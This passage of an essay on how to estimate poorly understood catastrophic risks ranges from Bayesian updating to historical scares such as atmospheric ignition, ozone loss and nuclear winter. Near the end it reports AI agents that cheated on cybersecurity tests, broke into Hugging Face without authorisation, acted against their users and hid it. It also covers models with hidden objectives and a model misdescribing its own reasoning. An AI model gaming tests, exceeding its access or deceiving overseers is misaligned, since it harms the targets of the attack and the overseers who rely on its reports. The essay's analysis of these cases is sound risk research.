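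When one commenter took Garfinkel to mean that people tend to overestimate new dangers, he replied that he was describing how a rational person should think. He gave the example of overpopulation. Paul Ehrlich's predictions of mass starvation failed, but Garfinkel thinks someone who had just heard about Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb*, and knew how many experts took it seriously, might reasonably have given the danger a 10 per cent chance.

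This 10 per cent is a credence that the risk is major, not the probability of a catastrophe. If a major risk has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and any other risk has none, the probability of a catastrophe is 5 per cent.

### Two slot machines

Garfinkel illustrates the argument with two slot machines. Each machine either always pays or never pays, and the player starts with a 10 per cent credence that any given machine pays. The payout is hidden, so pulling the lever doesn't show the player which kind of machine it is. One machine has a model number, so the player can phone the manufacturer and ask. The other has no model number. Pulling a lever stands for working on a risk, and a machine that pays stands for a risk where the work is needed.

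The manufacturer will most likely say that the labelled machine never pays. The player's credence that it pays then drops to almost zero, while their credence that the blank machine pays stays at 10 per cent. The player should now prefer the blank machine, although they have learned nothing about it. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the manufacturer confirms that the labelled machine pays, in which case the player should prefer the labelled machine.

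The blank machine will therefore usually rank first, but it still has a 90 per cent chance of paying nothing. If the labelled machine ranks first, it almost certainly pays. Someone who sees only the ranking can't tell which situation they are in, so the ranking is weak evidence about which machine is better, even though the player was right to rank them that way.

Garfinkel accepts the same conclusion about AI. He describes someone who thinks clearer reasoning would probably show that AI is not a far bigger risk than the others, but who can't rule out becoming much more worried. That person can coherently focus on AI while expecting that better-informed people will later think they worried too much. But in an earlier interview, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he said he would want the arguments to be much better analysed before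 he felt comfortable urging people to leave other good work for AI.

### Why not lower the estimate now?

If the player expects to become less optimistic about the labelled machine, it may seem that they should lower their credence before phoning. But they also have to allow for the small chance of a large increase. A rational person's present credence equals the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is:

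0.10 = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1

Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, a repost of the essay that partly inspired Garfinkel, explains that this rule applies to the average and doesn't require increases and decreases to be equally likely. In Lewis's example, a forecaster in January 2022 might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60 per cent chance of re-election as French president. Good news for Macron would raise this to 63 per cent, and bad news would lower it to 54. For the average to stay at 60, good news has to be twice as likely as bad news (two-thirds of 63 plus one-third of 54 is 60). The forecaster should expect to grow more confident, but can't move to 63 in advance, because bad news would lower the forecast by twice as much as good news would raise it.

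The rule also limits how much anyone can expect their worry to grow. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith points out that there can't be more than a 1 in x chance that a credence will rise to x times its present value. If a credence of 10 per cent had a 60 per cent chance of doubling, the average future credence would be at least 12 per cent, but the rule requires it to be 10. In the labelled machine example, the chance of a tenfold rise is 1 in 10, which is exactly the limit.

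Carlsmith applies the limit to Thorstad, who once put the risk from AI at one in five million and later called even that too generous. Anyone with that credence should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will ever see evidence that justifies raising it to 0.2 per cent. The limit applies equally to people who are almost certain of disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 99.99 per cent should think there is at most a 1 per cent chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99 per cent.

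Carlsmith thinks his first estimate failed a test of this kind. He had put the probability that the AI systems would arrive at 65 per cent and the probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent, which implied that he would put the danger at about 8 per cent once such systems existed. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be more frightened than that, so he decided that 5 per cent was too low. This reasoning works only if his future fear would be a response to evidence. As he notes, someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but shouldn't raise their estimate today for that reason.

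### Worry that rises before it falls

Garfinkel's 90 per cent refers to what someone will think once they understand the risk well. The next piece of evidence may still be more likely to increase their worry. Carlsmith gives an example from Katja Grace. A boat is travelling down a river that has an 80 per cent chance of ending in a waterfall. Any waterfall has a 10 per cent chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so. There is an 80 per cent chance that they will see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10 per cent. They will probably become more worried before they learn that the waterfall is small.

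Some views about AI have this structure. A person might expect very capable systems to arrive, think the danger from them is small but real, and see no way to check until late. Their worry should rise as the systems arrive, but only by an amount consistent with their earlier estimates. In the river example, a passenger who sees no sign and raises their estimate to 50 per cent must have learned something else or made a mistake.

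Time can also lower an estimate, even if nobody has learned more about how dangerous the thing is. Lewis observes that forecasts for events with a deadline tend to fall as time passes without the event. If a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of occurring within a century and the yearly risk is constant, then after 50 years without it, the chance for the remaining 50 is about 5 per cent.

The rule about averages applies to a time chosen in advance. Pruss (2023) illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Alan Hájek. A cable installer will come after 8 a.m. and by 4 p.m., and is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. Whenever he comes, there will have been a moment just after 8 when he hadn't arrived and an afternoon visit looked slightly more likely than before. Someone who reports their credence only at such moments will seem to break the rule. People who write about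 a risk mainly when it alarms them most would give a similarly distorted record.

None of this makes it reasonable to raise a credence when nothing relevant has happened, so Garfinkel's argument can't justify the increasing confidence that is part of Thorstad's definition of the regression to the inscrutable.

A record of scares that faded doesn't show that 10 per cent was too high either. Lewis imagines ten events that each have a 90 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 99 per cent every time will be closer than the 90 per cent consensus on about nine of them, but will score worse overall on a standard measure based on squared error, because the extra penalty for the one miss outweighs the gains on the rest. In the same way, a sceptic who gives every scare 1 per cent when 10 per cent is right will look wiser nine times in ten.

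### Where should a scare start?

A commenter on Garfinkel's post thought 10 per cent was too high for a first reaction of "hm, maybe". Many things could provoke that reaction, and the commenter expected about 99 per cent of them to look implausible later. If study would lower those to 1 per cent and raise the rest to certainty, the starting figure should be:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199

That is about 2 per cent. The commenter added that knowing many people had thought hard about a risk and were still worried could easily raise it back to 10 per cent. Garfinkel told another reader that his own figure was somewhat arbitrary and that he meant it only for the most plausible risks. For most scares, such as the collapse of honeybee populations, he would start below 1 per cent.

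With the commenter's numbers, the unexamined risk still ranks first, but only by a factor of two, since it stays at 2 per cent while the others fall to 1. A lead that small could be due entirely to a slight bias in favour of alarming ideas. In the slot machine example, the lead was enormous because the labelled machine fell to almost nothing.

Another commenter asked why people would stay fixated on the unknowable option when they could keep looking for one that definitely pays. If ten risks can be examined and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of proving serious, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That risk would then outrank the unexamined one. The table gives the chance that the unexamined risk still ranks highest.

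| Risks that researchers can examine | If each has a 10% chance of proving serious | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

Garfinkel agreed that his story works only if very few risks look serious at first. He suggested about six: nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change, and overpopulation with resource depletion. If AI were the only one that nobody could examine, it would have a 59 per cent chance of ending up as the most worrying. Accepting one objection also weakens the other. If only 1 scare in 100 is real, the starting figure should be lower, but the unexamined risk will then nearly always remain the most worrying, even with ten or twenty others to examine.

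The same commenter proposed another reason why an uncertain risk might rank above a confirmed one. People tend to stop an activity once they know it is dangerous, so a confirmed risk may soon end, while an activity that might be dangerous continues until somebody proves that it is.

### What the cleared risks say about the rest

In Garfinkel's example, a phone call about one machine gives no information about the other. To include Thorstad's point that failed warnings count against the remaining ones, suppose the player doesn't know what share of the casino's machines pay, and gives the initial guess of 1 in 10 the same weight as if they had seen ten machines, one of which paid. If the player then finds ten more that never pay, the estimated chance that the blank machine pays falls to 1 in 20.

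Thorstad is right that the estimate should fall in such a case, but the blank machine still ranks first, at 5 per cent. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to reduce the worry than to change the ranking. How far the estimate should fall depends on how firmly the player held the original guess.

It also matters why a risk remains unexamined, because a failed attempt to settle the question may itself be evidence. Suppose researchers could clear 80 per cent of harmless risks but confirm only 20 per cent of dangerous ones. If a risk had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous before they studied it and is still unsettled, that chance should rise to about 31 per cent, because most harmless risks would have been cleared. If they could instead confirm 80 per cent of dangerous risks but clear only 20 per cent of harmless ones, the chance should fall to about 3 per cent. Garfinkel's view that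 even a harmless AI would be hard to clear suggests that the failure to clear AI is not much evidence of danger.

People who are very worried about AI sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. Garfinkel points out that this question assumes a high starting credence that evidence has to lower, whereas he starts low and wants evidence before raising his estimate. One commenter argued for starting high because people can predict how powerful a technology will be even if they can't study what it will do with that power. Given AI systems more powerful than humans, the commenter thought 50 per cent might be a reasonable starting estimate. A catastrophe does require power, so evidence that AI systems will be powerful should raise the estimate. But that evidence doesn't show what such systems would want, which the general theories of power-seeking also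 failed to establish. Garfinkel adds that his argument doesn't apply to people who find the existing case for AI risk almost decisive, since they don't think the risk is hard to assess.

### Can a lack of understanding cause the harm?

Some technologies are more dangerous when they are poorly understood, because their operators could prevent accidents if they understood them better. The lack of understanding also makes the danger harder to estimate. With a slot machine, it affects only the estimate, since calling the manufacturer to ask about the odds doesn't change whether the machine pays.

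Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim about AI. As Lawfare describes their argument, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a neural network and let an optimisation process adjust them over months of training on trillions of words. These numbers, called weights, determine what the system does, but nobody can read them line by line the way they can read ordinary software. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that their book compares the work more to alchemy than to science.

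Their argument also depends on how many attempts people will get. In *AGI ruin*, an earlier list of dangers, Yudkowsky (2022) thinks people could solve the problem of controlling AI if they had a hundred years and could retry as often as they liked, as scientists usually can. He gives the example of the sigmoid, a mathematical function that most neural networks used for decades until researchers adopted a simpler one that worked much better. He expects the first attempt to control a dangerous system to rely on methods like the sigmoid, because nobody will yet have found the simple methods that work.

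### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow gives a more general account of how poor understanding leads to accidents. He developed it after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong at once. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a fault in a new safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the combination produced instrument readings that were accurate yet misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made things worse. More than half of the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not realized what was happening.

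Perrow thinks such accidents are "normal" in systems with two properties, though they may be rare. One is interactive complexity, meaning the parts can affect each other in ways nobody anticipated. The other is tight coupling, meaning a failure spreads quickly and leaves little time or slack to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people understand why it fails even if they can't stop the water. A nuclear plant has both properties, so its operators can be baffled and short of time.

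More safety equipment may not solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that extra safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Other researchers have argued that organisations can run dangerous systems reliably with good training and a strong commitment to safety. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's fitted them better.

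Perrow's evidence supports only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. He doesn't count the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal, or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, as true system accidents, because he thinks people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He also thinks catastrophes are hard to produce. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, but only because it combined a large release, the right wind, people living nearby who had no warning, and a poor emergency response. The American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential, but none met the other conditions.

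Perrow drew a similar lesson from the year 2000, when many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would cause each other to fail. Some did fail, but the failures didn't spread, partly because people had repaired so many systems in advance. He took this as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. His theory gives a good reason to expect accidents in complicated systems that people don't fully understand, but much less reason to expect such an accident to destroy humanity.

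Engineers understood the pumps and valves in Perrow's example of Three Mile Island but were surprised by how they interacted. With the large neural networks that Yudkowsky discusses, engineers may not understand what the individual parts do, which makes the networks harder to repair by design. A neural network could also try to get around its operators, which a reactor can't do. Perrow's cases offer no evidence about how often that would happen.

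### Anaesthesia and other things people used before they understood them

People have used many technologies safely without knowing how they worked. In 1846 the dentist William Morton publicly demonstrated ether as an anaesthetic in Boston, and surgeons adopted it within months. More than a century later, scientists still disagreed about how anaesthetics make people unconscious. Aspirin had been on sale for over 70 years when John Vane and his colleagues worked out its main mechanism in 1971.

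Anaesthesia was not safe at first. In 1848 a healthy 15-year-old, Hannah Greener, died under chloroform during a minor operation on her toe. A large American study of operations between 1948 and 1952 found that anaesthesia caused or contributed to about one death in 1,560 cases. For healthy patients in rich countries the figure is now closer to one in 100,000. Much of the improvement came from better drugs, training and monitors for oxygen and breathing, which doctors developed without a complete theory of consciousness.

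Doctors could learn this way because they saw most mistakes within minutes, could often reduce the dose, and treated one patient at a time. Even when a patient died, others survived to learn from the mistake. People who worked with radium in the 1910s and 1920s discovered its harms much more slowly. Factory workers in the United States licked their brushes to a point while painting watch dials with radium paint, and many developed fatal bone disease or cancer years later. By then, many others had swallowed the paint too.

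Anaesthesia therefore shows that a technology isn't necessarily dangerous just because nobody understands it, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares. They think AI will lack the conditions that allowed doctors to learn, because a superintelligence might prevent people from correcting it and leave no survivors to try again. Their critics can dispute this without claiming to understand neural networks. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, for example, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares greatly underestimate how easily humans could keep control. If that is right, developers may be able to learn from failures as doctors did. So the disagreement is mostly about how much power the systems would have and how quickly people could respond.

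### How much can researchers read inside a neural network?

Neural networks are also less opaque than a list of 500 billion numbers suggests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of its language models. When they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an internal pattern corresponding to Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This shows that the pattern was a cause of the answer, not just correlated with it.

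They also found that the model's explanation of how it reached an answer could be wrong. It added two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when they asked how, its answer described the method children learn at school. The researchers got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only part of the computation.

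In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, also from 2025, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using a mix of internal analysis, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. This is encouraging, but the teams knew they were looking for something, and the model was not capable enough to overpower anyone. We can't infer from this result how often such methods would miss an objective that nobody had planted in a much more capable system.

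### When opacity is dangerous

One way to tell whether a lack of understanding causes harm is to imagine that the people in charge suddenly understood the system, while the system stayed the same. If they could then prevent accidents they would otherwise have missed, their ignorance was part of the danger. At Three Mile Island, operators who knew the true state of the reactor would have left the cooling water on. Perfect knowledge of a supervolcano's magma would give people time to store food or leave, but they still couldn't stop the eruption. Not knowing when it will erupt is therefore only a small part of the danger.

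It also matters who lacks the understanding. If a government kept the details of a reactor secret, outside critics couldn't estimate the risk, but the government's own engineers might understand the reactor very well. The secrecy wouldn't make a meltdown more likely unless it hid mistakes that the critics would have caught. Conversely, a company might publish everything about a neural network and still be unable to predict what it would do.

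The danger that opacity adds depends on how likely a serious fault is. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of developing one. If people who understand the system would correct 90 per cent of such faults in time, and people who don't would correct 50 per cent, a lack of understanding raises the risk of disaster from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. But if the chance of a serious fault were one in a million, the same lack of understanding would raise the risk only from one in 10 million to one in 2 million.

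If someone has already raised their estimate of the risk from AI because developers can't reliably predict or correct its behavior, they shouldn't raise it again because the risk is hard to study, since both adjustments may rest on the same ignorance. Research on neural networks could change the estimate by showing that a system is safer or more dangerous than people thought, though nobody can be sure beforehand which it will show. It could also reduce the danger itself by giving developers a way to find and remove faults, provided that they used it and didn't respond by building riskier systems.

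## What happened when poorly understood risks became easier to study?

Garfinkel predicted that people who come to understand a frightening risk will usually end up less worried about it. History offers a rough test of this, because researchers later managed to calculate, count or measure several dangers that had once been assessed mostly by argument.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so one reaction could set off others until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, who later said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than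 to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

Hans Bethe did some quick calculations and concluded that the reaction would die out, and the work went on. At the first test, in July 1945, physicists were still joking about igniting the atmosphere. The flash lasted so long that James Conant, a senior official who was watching, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin gave the full argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test. For a nuclear fire to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses it, so the three physicists compared the two rates over a wide range of temperatures. The main loss comes from radiation that electrons give off when they swerve past nuclei. This radiation escapes because air is almost transparent to it.

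Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used the more dangerous assumption wherever there was uncertainty. The calculated energy losses were still larger than the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. Only a bomb far bigger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. In such a large volume, the radiation would also collide with fast electrons and carry off more of their energy.

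Konopinski and his colleagues wrote that their argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations, and they recommended further work. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood returned to the problem in 1979 with better physics and reached the same conclusion. The assessed risk clearly fell, although the people in charge had accepted it before the test based on much rougher calculations.

### The famines of the 1970s

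Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation in *The Population Bomb* looked more reasonable in 1968 than it does now. A famine in China had killed tens of millions of people less than ten years earlier. The world's population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and India had needed huge shipments of American grain after droughts in 1965 and 1966. Ehrlich wasn't the only one to draw this conclusion. In 1967 William and Paul Paddock had published a book called *Famine 1975!*

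Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people in the 1970s, rather than hundreds of millions. Norman Borlaug and other plant breeders had developed short, sturdy wheat that could hold up a heavy head of grain. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Birth rates also fell, from an average of about five children per woman in the late 1960s to slightly more than two now.

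Ehrlich's famine forecast is a weaker example of a risk that became easier to study. Demographers and agricultural economists already had good figures for population and harvests in 1968. Ehrlich misjudged how breeders, farmers, governments and parents would behave, and his error became clear mostly because his deadline passed. His book wasn't responsible for the harvests either, because India had already bought large amounts of the new seed in 1966. But fear of hunger had helped persuade governments and foundations to pay for the breeding work.

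### Asteroids

Few scientists worried about asteroids before 1980. That year, Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay in Italy, laid down when the dinosaurs died out, contained about 30 times the usual amount of iridium. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. Concern grew as other evidence came in. In 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated that an American's lifetime chance of dying because of an impact was about 1 in 20,000, similar to the chance of dying in an air crash. Most of that risk came from rare impacts large enough to ruin harvests around the world.

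In 1998, NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and it passed that target a little over ten years later. According to Ord's *The Precipice*, an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in about one century in 6,000. Astronomers found about 95 per cent of these asteroids and showed that none was on course to hit soon, which left only the undiscovered 5 per cent as a threat. This reduced the chance of an impact in the next century to about 1 in 120,000.

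This reduction came entirely from new information, as nobody had changed an asteroid's path. If astronomers had instead found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, the estimate would have jumped from 1 in 6,000 to near certainty.

### The ozone hole

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life on the surface from ultraviolet light. The American National Academy of Sciences estimated that if people kept using CFCs, the world would eventually lose about 7 per cent of its ozone. It raised that 1976 estimate to 16 per cent in 1979, then lowered it to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Someone reviewing the subject in 1984 could have concluded that further research had shown the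 problem to be smaller than it first seemed.

The next year Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. None of the models had predicted this, because they left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar stratosphere. These reactions convert chlorine into compounds that destroy ozone quickly. In Ord and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of the model. The estimates had become smaller over ten years of refinement but were still wrong.

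In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs, and they later banned nearly all of them. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world without those rules and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. The danger was therefore real, and it is low today because of the rules.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983, Sagan and four colleagues predicted that smoke from a large nuclear war would cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25 °C, even in summer. In another paper that year, Ehrlich, Sagan and others wrote that human extinction could not be ruled out. The climate model behind these claims had only one dimension, height, so it left out winds, seasons and the heat stored in the oceans.

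In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model to study nuclear winter and found much milder cooling than earlier studies had. They compared it to autumn. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells. Sagan had warned that the smoke might disrupt harvests in Asia, but most of it stayed low and its effects were regional. By then nuclear winter seemed less dangerous than it had at first.

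Alan Robock and colleagues reversed this in 2007. Using a modern climate model, they found that sunlight would heat the soot and lift it higher, where rain could not wash it out. A war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere would cool the world by 7 or 8 °C on average, and much of that cooling would last for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after such a war. But in 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that they would lift far less soot than Robock's group assumed. Robock and his colleagues replied that the simulated city had too little in it to burn.

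After forty years, researchers studying nuclear winter still disagree mainly about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. That depends on how much fuel a city contains, how much of it burns, how much of that becomes soot and how much of the soot rises high enough. If two groups' estimates differ by a factor of two on each of these, all in the same direction, their answers differ by a factor of 16. Studying small fires can help narrow the range, but nobody can safely burn a city as a test. Researchers have become more confident that even a very severe nuclear winter would probably leave survivors in places such as New Zealand.

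### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025 language models were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an organiser of a later trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This made it seem plausible that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, though a written test doesn't show whether someone can do the laboratory work.

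Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models with some safety filters turned off. Both groups spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on separate tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

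With only nine successes in total, the comparison can't rule out much. Its 95 per cent interval runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they got, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The people with language models also got further on average. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

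The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants never had to link the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, and many were not good at using the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

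The laboratory trial also tested models that developers have since replaced. A recent review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes a later study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, though on computer tasks rather than laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the original participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Some of the failures may therefore have come from the models and not from a lack of practical skill. Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models yet. A finding about language models can be out of date within a year, unlike a finding about nitrogen nuclei, which behave as they did in 1946.

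This case is unusual because forecasters gave risk estimates before and after the study. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of people with language models would finish the core tasks, about five times the real figure. The respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after they learned the study's results. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

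The trial dealt with only one route to an outbreak, so even a very surprising result could reasonably lower the overall forecast by only a third. If someone had attributed a third of their original 0.3 per cent to novices with AI, ruling out that route would still leave 0.2 per cent from laboratory accidents, governments and trained scientists. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts before they answered again, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

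Forecasters expected to revise their estimates further in the other direction. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of people without them, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

Even such a result would leave open the largest question, which is whether a lack of knowledge is what prevents biological attacks. Steph Batalis, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says this is hard to tell because there have been fewer than a couple of dozen attacks in all of history. American universities award almost 10,000 doctorates in the biological sciences every year, and hardly anyone with that training has tried to use a biological weapon.

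### AI agents on real systems

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out digital tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI had been testing the agents and had not authorised the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated it over several days. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the attack grew out of an effort by about 1,200 agents working together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible to pass honestly.

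The Hugging Face incident was the most serious of many such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of those agents tried to hide what they had done.

These events are most relevant to the early premises of Carlsmith's argument. Agents that jointly attack a real company show much of the planning ability his first premise requires, though not necessarily the other abilities. The incidents also support his third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, because companies failed to prevent such behaviour despite having strong reasons to do so. But OpenAI was testing these agents' ability to hack, so their conduct is weaker evidence about systems given ordinary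 tasks.

The agents also sought access to other people's computers to do well on a test, the kind of behaviour instrumental convergence predicts. In Thorstad's terms, this is some evidence for Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents will seek power. It is much weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because trying to do well on a test is very far from seeking permanent control over humanity.

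Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and nothing like that happened. The evidence is mixed on the fifth premise, that people would fail to stop the problem from growing. The agents got into a series of systems over two months without anyone realising what they were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI then slowed some of its research and strengthened its security. These events don't show whether people could regain control from a much more capable system. The sixth premise, that a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, depends mostly on values, so no incident of this kind could settle it.

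Researchers can now study real misbehaviour instead of only thought experiments, but doing so is difficult. OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and limited it to the week of the attack. The investigators had so many records that they had to rely on an AI model to read them, and that model was one of those that had taken part in the attack. The Indian Express reports that METR's chief scientist found the AI analysis very credulous about the agents' own reasoning. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

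No survey seems to have compared AI risk estimates before and after the incident, as one did for the biology trial. Individual reactions suggest that some people became more worried. In *the hugging face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. Mother Jones quotes her saying that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how close the event came to a takeover, not estimating the probability of one. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the incident matched what people worried about AI had long predicted, on more levels than he had thought possible.

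The likelihood ratio determines how far a successful prediction should move an estimate. Suppose such an incident had an 80 per cent chance of happening by now if Carlsmith's third premise is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. His 40 per cent probability for that premise would rise to about 57 per cent. With his other figures unchanged, his overall estimate would rise from 5.1 to about 7.3 per cent. A critic who always expected some early agents to misbehave, and expected developers to correct them, would use a likelihood ratio closer to 1 and change their estimate less.

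### How much the cases prove

The table compares the current assessment of each danger with the one that followed the first serious warning.

| Danger | Direction since the first serious warning | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere | Down | Calculation |
| Mass famine in the 1970s | Down | New crops and lower birth rates |
| Asteroid impact | Up, then down | Fossil and crater evidence, then surveys |
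| Ozone loss | Down, up in 1985, then down | Models, measurements, then a ban on CFCs |
| Nuclear winter | Up and down, still disputed | Disagreement about smoke |
| Novices using AI to make a virus | Slightly down for mid-2025 models | One trial |
| AI agents acting without permission | Up, in some investigators' view | Real incidents |

The two AI cases are too recent to count. Among the other five, the fears about the atmosphere, famine and asteroids shrank with closer study or the passing of time. The ozone problem proved worse than scientists had expected, and nuclear winter is unresolved. Garfinkel's prediction therefore looks right more often than wrong. But even if these five were a random sample, three out of five would be compatible with fears shrinking in anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent of such cases.

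The count also depends on the year it is made. In 1984, ozone depletion would have counted as a fear that had faded, and in 1995 nuclear winter would have too. Asteroids would have looked like a growing danger in 1994 but a small one by 2011.

These cases are also not a random sample. Writers return to the ozone hole because it was real and to the fear of igniting the atmosphere because it makes a good story, while duller false alarms are forgotten. In 1969, for example, the physicist F. J. Donahoe warned in *Nature* that "polywater", a thick form of water that Soviet chemists had reported, might convert all the water on Earth into polywater if it escaped. Chemists soon found that it was ordinary water with impurities, and few people now remember the scare. A complete list would probably contain many more such cases, which would favour Garfinkel's view.

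A list of past fears also leaves out dangers that nobody feared until they did harm. For more than forty years, engineers regarded CFCs as exceptionally safe because they don't burn and aren't poisonous. Looking only at what became of old warnings misses such cases and makes people seem better at spotting danger than they are.

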